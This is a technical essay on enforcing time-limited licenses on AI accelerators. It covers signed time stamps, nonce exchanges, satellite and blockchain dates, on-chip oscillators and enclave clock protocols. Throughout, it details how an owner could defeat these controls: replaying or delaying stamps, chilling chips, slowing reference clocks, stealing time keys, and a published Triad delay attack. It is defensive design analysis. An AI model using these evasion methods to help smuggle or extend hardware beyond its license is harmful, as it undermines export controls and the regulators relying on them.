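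In 2012 Amir Rahmati and colleagues built a timer, TARDIS, that applies this principle to a chip's ordinary working memory. The cells lose their contents at different times after a power cut, so the proportion that has decayed indicates how much time has passed. They designed it for smartcards and radio tags, which have no battery, and measured intervals from seconds to several hours depending on the hardware. The main difficulties were temperature and differences between chips. Later designs for battery-free sensors measure how far a dedicated capacitor has discharged.

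None of these methods can time a year in storage, but they could distinguish a reboot from a long outage, which would spare an honest owner most of the inconvenience of having no battery. If the capacitor still holds some charge, the chip adds the estimated outage to its clock and continues. If it is empty, the chip treats the time as unknown and requires a signed message. The capacitor has to be on the chip itself, because an owner could connect a small battery to an external one and make every outage look instantaneous.

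Cooling the chip is a harder attack to rule out. Leakage in silicon falls by roughly half for every 10 °C of cooling, so in a freezer 40 °C below room temperature, the clock would record a 16-hour outage as about one hour. If a thief kept a stolen accelerator in the freezer and switched it on briefly every 16 hours to recharge the capacitor, its clock would advance only about 23 days in a year. Limiting restarts would prevent this: if each license allowed 20 short outages before the chip required a signed time, the freezer could hide at most 300 hours, or 12.5 days.

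## Bringing in the time from outside

A chip with no battery, or a dead one, can learn the date only from a message, which a technician can carry in on a memory stick. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines a format for signed time stamps that people can store as files and send by email. A time authority signs each stamp. The chip holds the authority's public key and trusts the authority to give the correct time.

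### Why a signed date can be old

If an honest authority signs a statement that the time is noon on March 1, a chip that receives the statement can determine that noon on March 1 has passed, but not how long ago.

Comparing two deliveries proves this. In one, the owner gives the chip the statement at once. In the other, the owner leaves the chip in a crate and delivers the same statement on August 28. The message is the same in both cases, and because no clock ran in the crate, so is the chip's memory. The firmware must therefore make the same decision both times. A rule that rejects the statement in August would also reject it in March, which would make the rule useless.

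*Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) proves that this limit applies to every system that sends the time in one direction only. The receiver can't distinguish a delayed signal from an error of the same size in its own clock, because both produce the same measurement. Cryptography doesn't help, because the delayed signal is genuine.

A 90-day license might run from January 1 to April 1, 2027, on a chip that has no battery and requires a signed time stamp whenever it starts. On January 2 the owner collects a time stamp and puts the chip in storage. On September 1 the owner switches the chip on and delivers the stamp. The chip accepts January 2 as the date, calculates that 89 days remain, and counts them with its own timer. It stops on November 29, which is 242 days after the license ended.

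If the chip keeps its latest accepted time in memory that the owner can't reset to an earlier value, the trick works only once. Otherwise the owner can restart the chip, deliver the same stamp, and get another 89 days.

Requiring timestamps more often doesn't stop the owner from delaying them. If the chip requires a new stamp every day, the owner can collect one a day from January to April and deliver them at the same pace from September. Withholding the stamps turns a license with a deadline into one that limits powered-on time.

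A one-way stamp can still raise the chip's minimum time, but only if the owner delivers it.

### Sending a question first

The chip can limit the age of a stamp by sending a nonce and timing the reply:

1. The chip generates a nonce, keeps it in working memory, and starts a timer.
2. The owner takes the nonce to the time authority, over a network or by courier.
3. The authority signs the nonce together with the current time, *t*.
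4. When the reply arrives, the chip checks the signature and the nonce, then reads the wait, *D*, from its timer.

The authority can't have signed the nonce before the chip created it, so the signature is at most *D* old. If the chip's timer is honest, the true time *T* when the reply arrives satisfies

*t* ≤ *T* ≤ *t* + *D*.

Suppose the chip sends its nonce at 9 a.m. on March 3, the authority signs it at 9 a.m. on March 5, and the reply arrives at 9 a.m. on March 8. The chip measures a wait of five days, which places the current time between 9 a.m. on March 5 and 9 a.m. on March 10.

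For a license check, the chip should use the later limit. Its clock will then be two days ahead of the true time, because the request took two days to reach the authority. An owner who holds the reply for another 20 days gains nothing. The wait grows to 25 days, which moves the later limit to March 30. The true date is then March 28, so the chip is still two days ahead. If it used the earlier limit, it would be 23 days behind.

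*Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (Anderson, Lo and Walter, 2024) derives equivalent limits for satellite navigation receivers and shows that an attacker's delays can only move the limits further apart. Network time protocols usually take the midpoint instead, assuming that the request and the reply take equally long to arrive. A chip's owner can make these times as unequal as they like. With the 25-day wait, the midpoint would set the chip's clock to March 17, almost 11 days behind.

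The chip should store both limits. The earlier one serves as the minimum time, and the chip compares the later one with the license's end date. Both move forward as the timer runs, and they drift apart because no timer is perfect. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), a specification for fetching approximate time, gives the rule that if the clock's rate can be wrong by a fraction *φ*, each limit moves outward by *dφ* after *d* seconds. With a 2 percent oscillator, each limit moves outward by 1.8 days over 90 days. The next exchange narrows the range again, since the true time must lie within both the old range and the new one.

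The chip must erase its nonce whenever it loses power and reject any later reply to that nonce. If the chip kept the nonce in flash, the owner could fetch the reply, unplug the chip for a year, and deliver the reply a few minutes after switching it back on. The timer would have counted only the time with power. An honest site that loses power while its courier is traveling has to start again with a new nonce.

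### What a slow clock does to the limit

If the chip's timer runs at a fraction *r* of its proper speed, a measured wait of *D* really lasted *D*/*r*. The chip's later limit can then be too early by as much as

*D*/*r* − *D* = *D*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

When a timer measures a wait of seven days, the actual wait is 3.4 hours longer if the timer runs 2 percent slow, seven days longer if it runs at half speed, and 63 days longer if it runs at a tenth of normal speed. A stopped timer measures no wait, so the owner can hold the reply forever.

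The wait doesn't make the license any easier to stretch, though. Let the license end at time *E*. When the reply arrives, the chip allows itself *E* − *t* − *D* more time, which takes (*E* − *t* − *D*)/*r* in the real world. Adding the real wait, the chip stops no later than

*t* + *D*/*r* + (*E* − *t* − *D*)/*r* = *t* + (*E* − *t*)/*r*.

If the timer runs at half speed, a license with 90 days left when the authority signs it lasts at most 180 days, however the owner divides that time between waiting and computing. A timer good enough to enforce the license is therefore also good enough to time the courier.

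This assumes that the owner can't slow the timer more while the chip waits than while it computes. Swapping a crystal may be easier when the compute units are idle and there is no work to compare the clock with, so the chip should run its clock checks during the wait as well. Adams and colleagues advise a client without a clock to treat slow replies as suspect. A maximum wait of, say, 14 days would limit an attacker who can slow the timer only during the wait, but not one who can stop it, because a stopped timer never reaches the maximum. (An owner can also vary the delays to make a slow clock look accurate, if the chip uses the replies to check its own rate.)

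Most systems that depend on synchronized clocks could not tolerate a courier's delay of a few days. Narula and Humphreys consider power grids and phone networks, which need errors well below a millisecond. Their conditions for security include knowing the normal round-trip time to within the alert limit, the largest error the system can tolerate. *Encryption is Futile* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for factory-grade network clocks. It finds that nobody can prevent delay attacks entirely, but that knowledge of the path gives a guaranteed maximum error. A license that can tolerate a 30-day overrun doesn't need such knowledge. A three-day wait creates at most three days of uncertainty, about 3 percent of a 90-day term, and the chip can count all of it against the owner.

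The wait doesn't have to interrupt work either. A chip can send its request 15 days before its license ends and keep computing until the reply comes. Only a new chip, or one that has lost the time, has to stay idle while it waits.

### Every new license carries a date

A chip's owner wants to deliver a license but has no reason to deliver a time stamp. The issuer can add the signing date to the license and sign both together with the chip's nonce, so that the owner can't use the license without also delivering the date. The chip then updates its time limits whenever it accepts a license. This adds only a few bytes to a message the issuer already has to sign.

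Petrie's firmware proposal already includes most of this exchange in its version for chips without safe memory. For sites without a network, Petrie suggests that owners could email their chips' identity numbers to the regulator. If the email included no nonces, the licenses would still work, but their dates would give the chip only the earlier limit on the current time.

A chip that uses the combined message may not need the date. If the license allows 90 days from the moment of signing, the chip can set a countdown to 90 days minus *D* when the message arrives, so the countdown ends before the 90 days do. But without a battery, the chip loses the countdown when it loses power and has to request a new message.

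After a power cut, the license is usually still valid and the chip only needs the date. It could get the date from a sealed on-site clock, a hardware security module with its own battery that answers nonces over the local network within a second. The license would name that clock's public key so that chips reject dates from any other clock. One good enclosure could serve 10,000 accelerators, which is far cheaper than sealing a clock into each. But an attacker who compromised it could defeat the time limits on all 10,000, so this approach suits inspected data centers better than countries with a smuggling problem.

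### Public sources of time

The license issuer can use a public source of time instead of running its own time service. The table compares four such sources for the case where a chip's owner is trying to make it accept a date earlier than the real one.

| Source | What a valid message shows | Does it need a reply channel? | How the owner can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-Stamp Protocol | An authority signed the chip's data at time *t* | Yes, but a courier can serve | Replay an old stamp if the chip sends no nonce; delay the reply, which only adds to *D* |
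| Roughtime | A server signed after the chip made its nonce, and vouches for the time to within a stated margin | Yes, but a courier can serve | Delay the reply, which only adds to *D* |
| Galileo satellites (OSNMA) | The navigation data came from Galileo, if the receiver already knows the time | No | Record the signal and replay it later; jam it or unplug the antenna |
| Bitcoin blockchain | Miners spent a known amount of computation on a block that states a time | Only to limit the block's age | Withhold newer blocks; mine false ones |

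Refusing to deliver any message is always possible, but it gains the owner nothing if the chip stops when it can't establish the time.

Companies use the Time-Stamp Protocol (RFC 3161) to show that a document existed before a certain date. The client sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the document, and the authority signs the hash and the time. For a license timer, the chip's nonce takes the document's place. The protocol's nonce field is optional, so the designer must either make it compulsory or put a fresh random value in the hash field. The reply also includes an accuracy figure, which the chip should add to the later limit.

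Roughtime is designed for devices that don't have the correct time. Such a device can't easily make a secure connection to a time server, because checking the server's certificate requires the date. With Roughtime, it needs only a list of servers and their long-term public keys. Each reply contains a time and a radius in seconds, and the server guarantees that the true time was within that radius when it handled the request. A server can reduce its computation by signing many requests at once with a hash tree, which would also reduce the signing load for licenses.

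Ladd and Dansarie tell a client to query at least three servers in sequence, and to repeat the sequence once. Each request after the first contains a hash of the previous answer and a new random value, which proves the order of the answers. With three servers, a courier would need six trips if the chip had to compute each request itself, but the calculations involve no secret, so a laptop at the connected end could do them. It could start from the chip's nonce, run the whole chain, and store all six answers and the random values on the memory stick. The chip could then recompute the hashes and confirm that every answer is newer than its nonce.

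The laptop should also check the signatures before the courier leaves, because Roughtime servers deliberately send some invalid replies to catch clients that don't verify them.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has not made Roughtime a full standard. Its steering group approved Roughtime for publication as an "Experimental" document, according to a March 17 notice that Ira (2026) forwarded in *Document Action*, commenting that cloud companies had already deployed it widely. On March 30 the document was still waiting for its final edit. The experimental status matters less to a chip designer than the signature scheme, Ed25519, which Ladd and Dansarie say will not be secure against quantum computers. A manufacturer that fixes Roughtime keys in hardware would have to replace the chip to change the scheme, so the keys should be stored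 in firmware.

### Satellite time and its circular requirement

A chip without network access could get the time from navigation satellites, which broadcast it to anyone with an antenna. Ordinary signals are easy to fake, but Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate their data through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, OSNMA became operational on July 24, 2025.

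A satellite can authenticate its navigation data by sending it with a short tag computed from a secret key, then releasing the key so the receiver can check the tag. Once the key is public, anyone can compute valid tags for false data. The receiver must therefore already know the time to be sure that the tag arrived before the key's release.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) prohibit a receiver from using the service unless its clock is synchronized with Galileo's to within 30 seconds, or within 330 seconds for authentication tags whose keys are released later. If the clock may be either fast or slow, the permitted error is 15 seconds each way, or 165 seconds for the tags with later keys. A battery-powered crystal accurate to 20 parts per million can drift by 15 seconds in under nine days and by 165 seconds in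 about 95 days. A chip that has spent four months in a crate could therefore be unable to use the service, although it needs the date more than a chip that has been running.

Even a receiver that qualifies doesn't get an authenticated time. According to the European Union's guidelines, OSNMA authenticates the content of the message but not its arrival time, from which the receiver calculates the time. An owner can record the signal and play it back through a cable into the antenna socket, with a delay that grows slowly enough to pass as clock drift. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the receiver needs an independent clock, set regularly through a two-way exchange with another source. They expect aircraft to do this during scheduled maintenance, much as a technician would bring a license to an isolated data center.

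The released keys are more useful to a license timer than the data they protect. Galileo computes the keys as a chain. Hashing a later key repeatedly gives the earlier ones and finally a root key, which Galileo signs. Nobody outside Galileo can calculate a key before its release, so a key scheduled for release at noon on June 1 shows that noon on June 1 has passed, even to a chip with no clock. At one key every 30 seconds, a year's chain would take about a million hashes to check. Each key is a free one-way time stamp that the chip doesn't have to request, but the owner can withhold it like any other.

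Two planned extensions don't change this. The European GNSS Service Centre is finishing qualification of a service that will authenticate the ranging signal, and EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* announces authentication for GPS navigation data. The first would make signals harder to forge, but a chip still couldn't determine how long someone had held a broadcast before passing it on. If a chip needed satellite reception to work, anyone with a jammer could also disable it from outside an honest operator's data center.

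### Dates from a blockchain

A public blockchain such as Bitcoin can provide the date without a time authority. Miners add a block about every ten minutes by running computers until they find one whose hash meets a strict condition. Each block contains a timestamp and the previous block's hash. A chip would need to check each block's 80-byte header, and a year of headers takes up about 4.2 megabytes. Miners choose the timestamps, but the network's rules keep them within a few hours of the real time, which is accurate enough for a license.

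The headers alone are a one-way stamp, so if the owner stops delivering them on March 1, the chip's calendar stops there. To prove that the headers are recent, the owner would pay a small fee to record the chip's nonce in a transaction, wait for a block to include it, and bring the chip that block and the blocks built on top of it.

The owner could still mine false blocks in private, starting from an old block and giving each new one an old date. Each block would cost roughly the reward it would have earned, 3.125 bitcoins plus fees. If the chip requires six blocks, a forgery would cost about 19 bitcoins, or just under $1 million at an illustrative $50,000 a coin, and would take someone with 1 percent of the network's computing power about four days. One hash can cover the nonces of 10,000 chips, so the cost per chip is about $94, which is trivial next to an accelerator worth $30,000.

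Requiring 1,000 blocks would raise the cost of forging a date to about $156 million, and someone with 1 percent of the network's power would need almost two years to mine them. An honest owner would wait a week for a date, which is acceptable for a license that lasts months. But the protection depends on Bitcoin's price and on most miners being honest for as long as the chip is in use, and no regulator controls either.

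### When the time authority is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the authority signs only true dates. Someone who steals its key can sign any date in reply to a fresh nonce, and the chip's measured wait won't show that the date is false. In August, the thief can sign "January 15" and make a license that ended in April look current.

The chip's stored minimum time limits the damage from forged dates, which can recover only the part of a license that the chip never used. A thief would gain almost the full term from a chip stolen in its first week and nothing from one that ran until its license ended. This holds only if the thief cannot sign licenses, so the time key and the license key should be separate. Adams and colleagues require a time authority to use its key only for signing timestamps.

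The usual response to a stolen key is to revoke it and publish a list of revoked keys. An offline chip gets that list from its owner, who can withhold it. The issuer can include the list in every license, which the owner has to deliver, but a thief whose chips hold unexpired licenses won't need a new one for months.

Keys that expire quickly offer limited protection. A Roughtime server keeps its long-term key offline and signs replies with a temporary key, whose certificate sets the earliest and latest times it may sign. Ladd and Dansarie warn that a stolen temporary key remains dangerous after it expires, because the thief can still sign times within its permitted period. Someone trying to extend a license wants the chip to accept old times like these.

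Requiring several authorities to sign, as Petrie and Foster propose for licenses, protects against stolen keys and honest mistakes. For dates, the chip also needs a rule for when the signers disagree. If it took the latest date, one faulty server could expire every license, and if it took the earliest, one stolen key would be enough to cheat.

Suppose instead that there are six authorities, and the chip needs separate stamps on its nonce from any five. It sorts the five dates and uses the second latest. A forger would need four stolen keys to make that date early, and it would be late only if at least two authorities gave late dates. The chip can still get its five stamps if one authority is offline. The designer can adjust these numbers depending on whether key theft or wrongful expiry is the larger worry.

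The six could instead produce one joint signature on one date, which is quicker to check. Each would then have to compare the proposed date with its own clock before signing, because the chip could no longer detect a disagreement between them.

Roughtime adds a way to prove that a server was wrong. If one server answers 10:00:00 with a radius of 3 seconds, and the next server in the chain answers 9:50:00 with the same radius, the second time is earlier than the first by far more than the margins allow. Anyone can check the chained answers and confirm that at least one server signed a false time. Two answers don't show which server was wrong, which is one reason to ask three servers. An owner who benefits from the error won't report it, so the issuer would have to ask for the saved answers at the next renewal.

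An authority could also stop signing, which would halt chips that need a date after a power cut, even if their licenses had months left. A government that lacked the votes to refuse a license could therefore get the same result by controlling the clock. A general-purpose time-stamping service is harder to use this way. Under the rules in Adams and colleagues, the authority must not examine the hash it signs beyond checking its length, or name the requester in the stamp. If the chip hashes its nonce and the owner sends the request through an ordinary account, the authority can't distinguish it from a law firm's request to stamp a contract.

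## Detecting a clock that has been slowed

An owner who resets a counter or removes its battery leaves something for the firmware to find, such as a missing random number or a record that doesn't match. Slowing a clock leaves no such trace. The count keeps rising and every stored record is valid, but each counted day takes longer than a real one. This affects any license that limits hours or ends on a date. (A meter that counts the compute units' own clock is safe, because slowing that clock slows the work too.)

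### Where an accelerator's clocks come from

An accelerator makes its fast clocks from a slow reference signal that enters the chip from the circuit board. A circuit called a phase-locked loop multiplies the signal's frequency. A 100 MHz reference multiplied by 17 gives 1.7 GHz, roughly an H100's clock speed. The loop fixes only the ratio, so if someone lowers the reference to 90 MHz, the chip runs at 1.53 GHz, and a timer driven by the same reference runs 10 percent slow even though every circuit on the chip is working correctly.

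The reference clock usually comes from hardware that the owner can replace. The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* defines a common format for accelerator modules that plug into a baseboard. The baseboard supplies a 100 MHz reference clock, a second 100 MHz clock and optionally one at 156.25 MHz. An owner who builds or modifies a baseboard can therefore change the clocks supplied to every module on it without opening any of them. Other designs put a crystal next to the chip. Nvidia's GPUs of the late 2000s used both kinds of source, according to envytools' *G80:GT215 clocks*, a set of unofficial hardware notes.

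Hobbyists already replace the reference clock to make graphics cards faster. Andreadis's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D hits record 4 GHz in impressive OC mod* reports that a team connected an external clock board to one of Nvidia's consumer cards and raised its 27 MHz reference by 6.3 percent. All the GPU's frequencies rose with it. A smuggler would use the same kind of board to lower the reference frequency.

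Industry standards require an accurate reference clock, but they don't protect a license timer from being slowed. Texas Instruments (2022) gives the tolerance for the 100 MHz clock of PCIe, the usual link between a processor and an accelerator, as 300 parts per million, or 100 for the fifth generation. A clock running slow by 100 parts per million would lose only 13 minutes in 90 days. However, manufacturers follow these limits so that their products work together, and a chip may not enforce them. If the processor and the accelerator share one reference clock, slowing it slows both ends of the link, and they may go on communicating normally.

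### A second oscillator on the chip

To notice a slow reference, the chip needs something to compare it with, and the simplest candidate is a ring oscillator. This is a loop with an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Because the number is odd, the signal can never settle, and it keeps circulating. If there are *N* inverters and each takes a time *t* to switch, the frequency is

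*f* = 1/(2*Nt*).

A ring oscillator made of 101 inverters that take 5 trillionths of a second each runs at about 1 GHz. It has no clock input, so an owner can't slow it by changing the crystal.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, already includes the comparison circuit. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the chip counts the cycles of each main clock during one cycle of a slow, always-on clock. If the main clock runs at 24 MHz and the slow one at 200 kHz, the count should be 120. Slowing the main clock by 10 percent lowers the count to 108. Software sets a minimum and a maximum, and the hardware registers an error if the count falls outside them.

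The count needs a maximum as well as a minimum, because an owner who slows the always-on clock instead makes the main clock look fast, raising the count to 133. Neither error shows which clock changed, so a license timer has to treat both as possible tampering.

The smallest error OpenTitan can detect this way is one cycle in 120, or about 0.83 percent. A license timer could detect much smaller errors by counting for a full second. It would also have to lock the limits so that the owner's software couldn't widen them, and OpenTitan supports such a lock. OpenTitan can switch to external clocks when debugging is enabled, but its designers warn against using the frequency checks in that mode, so a license timer should not run in it.

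Comparing two clocks is useful only if the owner can't slow both by the same proportion. Two clocks that the chip derives from the same crystal always agree, however slow the crystal is. Two references from the baseboard are little better, since an owner who can change one can probably change the other to match.

### How much a ring oscillator varies

A ring oscillator's switching time *t* depends on voltage, temperature and small manufacturing differences. *A software controlled voltage tuning system using multi-purpose ring oscillators (2015)* concludes that this makes a ring unsuitable as a stable clock source on its own.

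Supply voltage affects a ring oscillator's frequency more than temperature does. Physicists have measured the effect of voltage because they use ring oscillators to monitor radiation damage in detector chips at CERN. In the calibration tests for *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (2024), the oscillators sped up by as much as 300 MHz when the supply rose from 1.0 to 1.3 volts. Warming the chip from −12 °C to room temperature changed the frequency by at most 20 MHz.

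Lowering the voltage slows a circuit much more sharply near the lowest voltage at which it works. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) describes an on-chip tamper detector built around a ring oscillator. In one version, the highest clock frequency the detector could follow fell from 3.13 GHz at 1.0 volt to 86 MHz at 0.4 volts. So if an owner can freely lower the ring's supply voltage, comparing the ring with the reference is almost useless.

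Heat usually slows a ring oscillator, because electric charge moves less easily through hot silicon. *A 26 ps RMS time-to-digital converter core for Spartan-6 FPGAs* (2013) measured a change of about 1.3 percent over 15 °C on a programmable chip. If the trend stayed linear, warming from 25 °C to 85 °C would slow the ring by about 5 percent. In *Ring oscillator performance of the ATLAS inner tracker pixel readout chip*, Khwaira, Lounis and colleagues (2026) found that every ring they tested between −40 °C and 60 °C also slowed as it warmed. But modern logic at low voltage can speed up with heat, so a designer has to measure the effect on the actual chip.

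Rings also slow as their transistors wear out, according to the review *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025). Wear therefore gives the owner more room to cheat over time. If the ring has lost 3 percent of its speed, the owner can slow the reference by another 3 percent without changing the ratio between them.

An attacker could try to speed up this wear with X-rays. After Khwaira and colleagues irradiated their chip for 25 days, its inverters took 48 percent longer to switch. That would slow the ring to about two-thirds of its original speed, and voltage and temperature sensors would not detect the change. But treating 10,000 accelerators for 25 days each with 20 X-ray machines would take 34 years, and the beam would also damage any computing circuits the attacker failed to shield.

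### What loose limits give away

A monitor that accepts a clock 10 percent slow lets a 90-day license run for 100 days. This assumes the monitor compares the clock with something that always runs at the right speed, which a ring oscillator doesn't.

Suppose that under normal conditions the ring can run faster or slower than its rated speed by a fraction *v*. On a cold morning, an honest owner's ring may run at 1 + *v* times its rated speed, which makes a perfectly good crystal look slow by comparison. To avoid stopping that chip, the monitor must accept a reference that runs at only 1/(1 + *v*) of the speed the ring implies. A dishonest owner can then heat the chip until the ring slows to 1 − *v* and lower the reference until it reaches the limit. The reference now runs at a fraction

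*r* = (1 − *v*)/(1 + *v*)

of its proper speed, so the owner gets the benefit of the ring's variation twice.

| Normal variation of the ring, either way | 90-day license if the owner slows only the reference | 90-day license if the owner slows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 days | 92 days |
| 5% | 95 days | 99 days |
| 10% | 99 days | 110 days |
| 20% | 108 days | 135 days |
| 30% | 117 days | 167 days |

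With a 30-day overrun limit, a variation of 10 percent is acceptable but 20 percent is not. These figures hold only if the owner can't push the ring outside its normal range, so the chip needs voltage and temperature limits as well as frequency limits. The tamper detector from the 2025 design worked from −40 °C to 125 °C and from 0.5 to 1.4 volts, and used about half a milliwatt. But it starts by locking on to the clock it monitors, so an owner who fitted a slow crystal before switching on the chip might not trigger it unless the designer had also stored the correct frequency in the chip.

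The chip could instead measure its voltage and temperature and correct the ring's reading, which allows tighter limits, but ordinary sensors may not be accurate enough. The Open Compute Project recommends that modules report voltage to within 2 percent and temperature to within 3 °C. On a 1.2-volt supply, a 2 percent error is 24 millivolts. At the rate measured in the CERN chips, up to 1 MHz per millivolt, that error would throw off the correction by up to 24 MHz, which is more than the ring's frequency changes between −12 °C and room temperature.

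Giving the oscillator its own steady power supply inside the chip is better. Designers know how to build internal oscillators that vary much less than a bare ring. The one in Microchip's CEC1712 is accurate to 2 percent, which would keep a 90-day license from running longer than 94 days. That accuracy applies only within the part's rated voltages and temperatures, so the chip still has to detect when it is operating outside those ranges.

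The crystal keeps time well for an honest owner, but its precision doesn't tighten any of these limits. If the owner is dishonest, the chip can be no more certain of the time than its internal oscillator allows.

### What to do when the clocks disagree

If a chip stopped at the first bad reading, false alarms would stop honest owners' chips. A chip that compares its clocks every second makes about 31.5 million comparisons a year, so wrongly stopping at most one chip in 1,000 a year would require no more than one false alarm in 31.5 billion comparisons. The firmware therefore has to wait until the disagreement has lasted for, say, an hour. But then an owner could run the clock slow for 59 minutes, run it at normal speed for one minute, and repeat.

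Counting license time by the faster clock removes this gain. With a ring oscillator accurate to within 10 percent, a 90-day license then lasts at most 100 days instead of 110, but a ring that ran 10 percent fast throughout would end an honest owner's license after 82 days. A compromise would be to trust the crystal while the two clocks differ only slightly, use the faster clock when they differ more, and stop the chip only if the gap is very large or lasts for days. A stopped chip would need a signed message before it could run again.

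The factory should measure the correct ratio once and burn it into fuses. The firmware must not measure the ratio again after an alarm and treat the result as normal, because an owner could then slow the crystal, let the alarm go off, and restart the chip with the slow crystal as the new standard.

### Experiments with enclaves

The best experimental evidence on slowed clocks comes from enclaves, protected programs on Intel processors that once had access to a trusted clock service. An enclave can read the processor's time stamp counter, which rises at a fixed rate, 2.9 billion ticks per second on the main test machine. But the operating system can interrupt the enclave at any moment and change the counter's value or scale while the enclave is paused.

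In *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023), three enclaves on a local network keep time together. After an interruption, an enclave stops relying on its own time and requests the time from the other two. If all three have been interrupted, it requests the time from an outside authority. Each enclave also checks its counter against the number of simple instructions it can execute in two milliseconds, and the software shuts the enclave down if the two differ by more than 5 percent. A second check, left to future work, would compare instruction speed with memory speed and allow a 10 percent difference.

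The instruction count is much steadier than those limits suggest. In a million trials, the count per millisecond stayed within a range of about 20 around 53,830, a spread of 0.04 percent. But it depends on the processor's speed setting, which the operating system controls, so Triad needed the memory comparison. In normal operation, the three clocks were off by less than half a millisecond on average and 28 milliseconds at worst. Triad's designers did not test it under attack.

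In *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025), Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne attacked the step in which a Triad enclave works out how fast its own counter runs. Triad's code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description and ran three enclaves and a time authority on one 32-core server.

In that step, the enclave asks the authority to reply at once to some requests and to wait one second before replying to others. The difference between the two tells it how far the counter rises in a second. The messages are encrypted, but an attacker can guess from the timing which replies are the delayed ones, and the attack needs nothing more:

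1. The attacker holds each one-second reply for an extra 100 milliseconds.
2. The counter rises by 3.19 billion between request and reply instead of 2.9 billion.
3. The enclave concludes that 3.19 billion counts make one second.
4. From then on, after a real second and 2.9 billion counts, the enclave's clock has advanced by only 0.91 seconds.

The slowed clock lost 91 milliseconds per second, which would stretch a 90-day license to 99 days. Only the enclave's figure for converting the counter's ticks into seconds was wrong. Checking the counter against the instruction count did not reveal the error because the counter was never altered.

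If the authority waits *w* seconds and the attacker adds *d* more, the clock runs at *w*/(*w* + *d*) of its proper speed. With a 100-second wait, the same 100-millisecond delay would slow the clock by only 0.1 percent. Triad could not wait that long because interruptions limited each measurement to about 1.6 seconds. NTP, the usual protocol for setting clocks over the internet, compares its readings over periods of 16 seconds to 36 hours.

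Delaying the immediate replies instead made the clock gain 113 milliseconds per second, and the error spread to the two honest enclaves. When a Triad enclave requests the time from the others, it adopts any reading later than its own, so the honest enclaves jumped forward to match the fast one. With time-limited licenses, one bad chip could sabotage its neighbors this way by using up their allowances.

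A slow clock's error didn't spread in this way, and frequent interruptions kept the clock within about 150 milliseconds of the others, because the enclave kept requesting the time from them. But a hostile operating system can also avoid interrupting an enclave. When interruptions came minutes apart, the slow clock fell behind without correction, and the enclave still reported the time to programs.

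Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *TriHaRd* to close these gaps. Each enclave measures its counter over a long period, for example 100 seconds, and then compares its clock with the authority's about once a minute. If nothing interrupts an enclave for 1.5 seconds, it stops trusting its own time and checks with the other enclaves anyway. The others can confirm its time or refuse to, but they never change it. With three enclaves, each needs one other to agree, so the system tolerates one dishonest machine. In general, it tolerates dishonest machines as long as they make up fewer than half.

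The table gives the results of their tests of both systems.

| | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| Error without an attack, one server | Grows by hundreds of microseconds per second or more | Stays within 50 microseconds |
| Error without an attack, separate cloud machines | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Stays within 1 millisecond |
| Share of time the clock is available without an attack | 99.8 to 99.9% | 99.98 to 99.995% |
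| Largest slowdown that went undetected | 10% | 0.007% |
| Error of the slowed clock | Grows by 93 milliseconds per second | Stays within 130 microseconds |

To cheat TriHaRd, the attacker lets the clock run slow and pushes the counter forward just before each check. An enclave treats a jump of more than 100 microseconds as an attack, and the checks come about every 1.5 seconds, so a single jump can hide a slowdown of only about 0.007 percent. Even if that error built up for 90 days, it would total nine minutes. The jumps also interrupt the enclave, which left its clock available only 60 percent of the time. If an accelerator could compute only while its clock was available, the owner would lose 40 percent of its computing time to gain those nine minutes.

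The researchers ran all the attack tests on a single server and simulated the counter jumps inside the enclave's code. They also had to imitate a processor feature for detecting interruptions, because the cloud machines lacked it.

### What carries over to accelerators

Some of TriHaRd's rules, unchanged, would improve a license timer. The chip should start its own checks on a schedule the owner can't postpone, and it should measure its clock rate over long periods. Accelerators have an advantage over enclaves because the manufacturer's firmware controls the chip directly and doesn't run under an operating system that can pause it.

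An accelerator is much harder to protect in another respect. Triad and TriHaRd defend against hostile software and trust the processor's hardware clock, but an accelerator's owner can change the crystal. If the same crystal sets the pace of both the time stamp counter and the instructions, slowing it slows both equally, so comparing them won't reveal the change. TriHaRd would still detect the slowdown because it checks the time with an outside authority every minute or so, which a disconnected chip can't do.

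A disconnected cluster also cannot rely on an honest majority. TriHaRd needs more than half of the machines to be honest, but a smuggler may own every accelerator in the cluster. If the owner slows 10,000 of them by 10 percent, their clocks will still agree with one another. Even within one server, eight modules may take their reference clock from the same baseboard.

Comparing the clocks of neighboring chips still has some value. If every chip counted down its license at the rate of the fastest clock in the cluster, the owner would have to modify all the boards before gaining anything. But Triad used this rule, and one fast clock made the others run fast too. Requiring several chips to agree on the faster rate would make a single fault harmless, but the cluster would then ignore the correct rate if only a few clocks still kept it.

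An outside authority can still help a chip that communicates by courier, because the dates on two signed replies show how much time passed between them. Suppose the authority signs them *P* days apart, and the chip rejects any reply that takes more than *D* days by its own timer. A timer at a fraction *r* of its proper speed counts *rP* days between the signatures. The owner can make this look longer by delaying the first request before the authority signs it and the second reply afterward, which adds up to 2*D* days. The slowdown therefore stays hidden as long as

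*r* ≥ 1 − 2*D*/*P*.

With 90 days between signatures and a three-day limit on replies, an owner can slow the clock to 93 percent of its proper speed undetected, which stretches 90 days to 96. With a seven-day limit, the owner can slow it to 84 percent, which stretches 90 days to 107. The timer must also run without interruption between the two replies, so a chip without a battery can make this check only if its power stays on.

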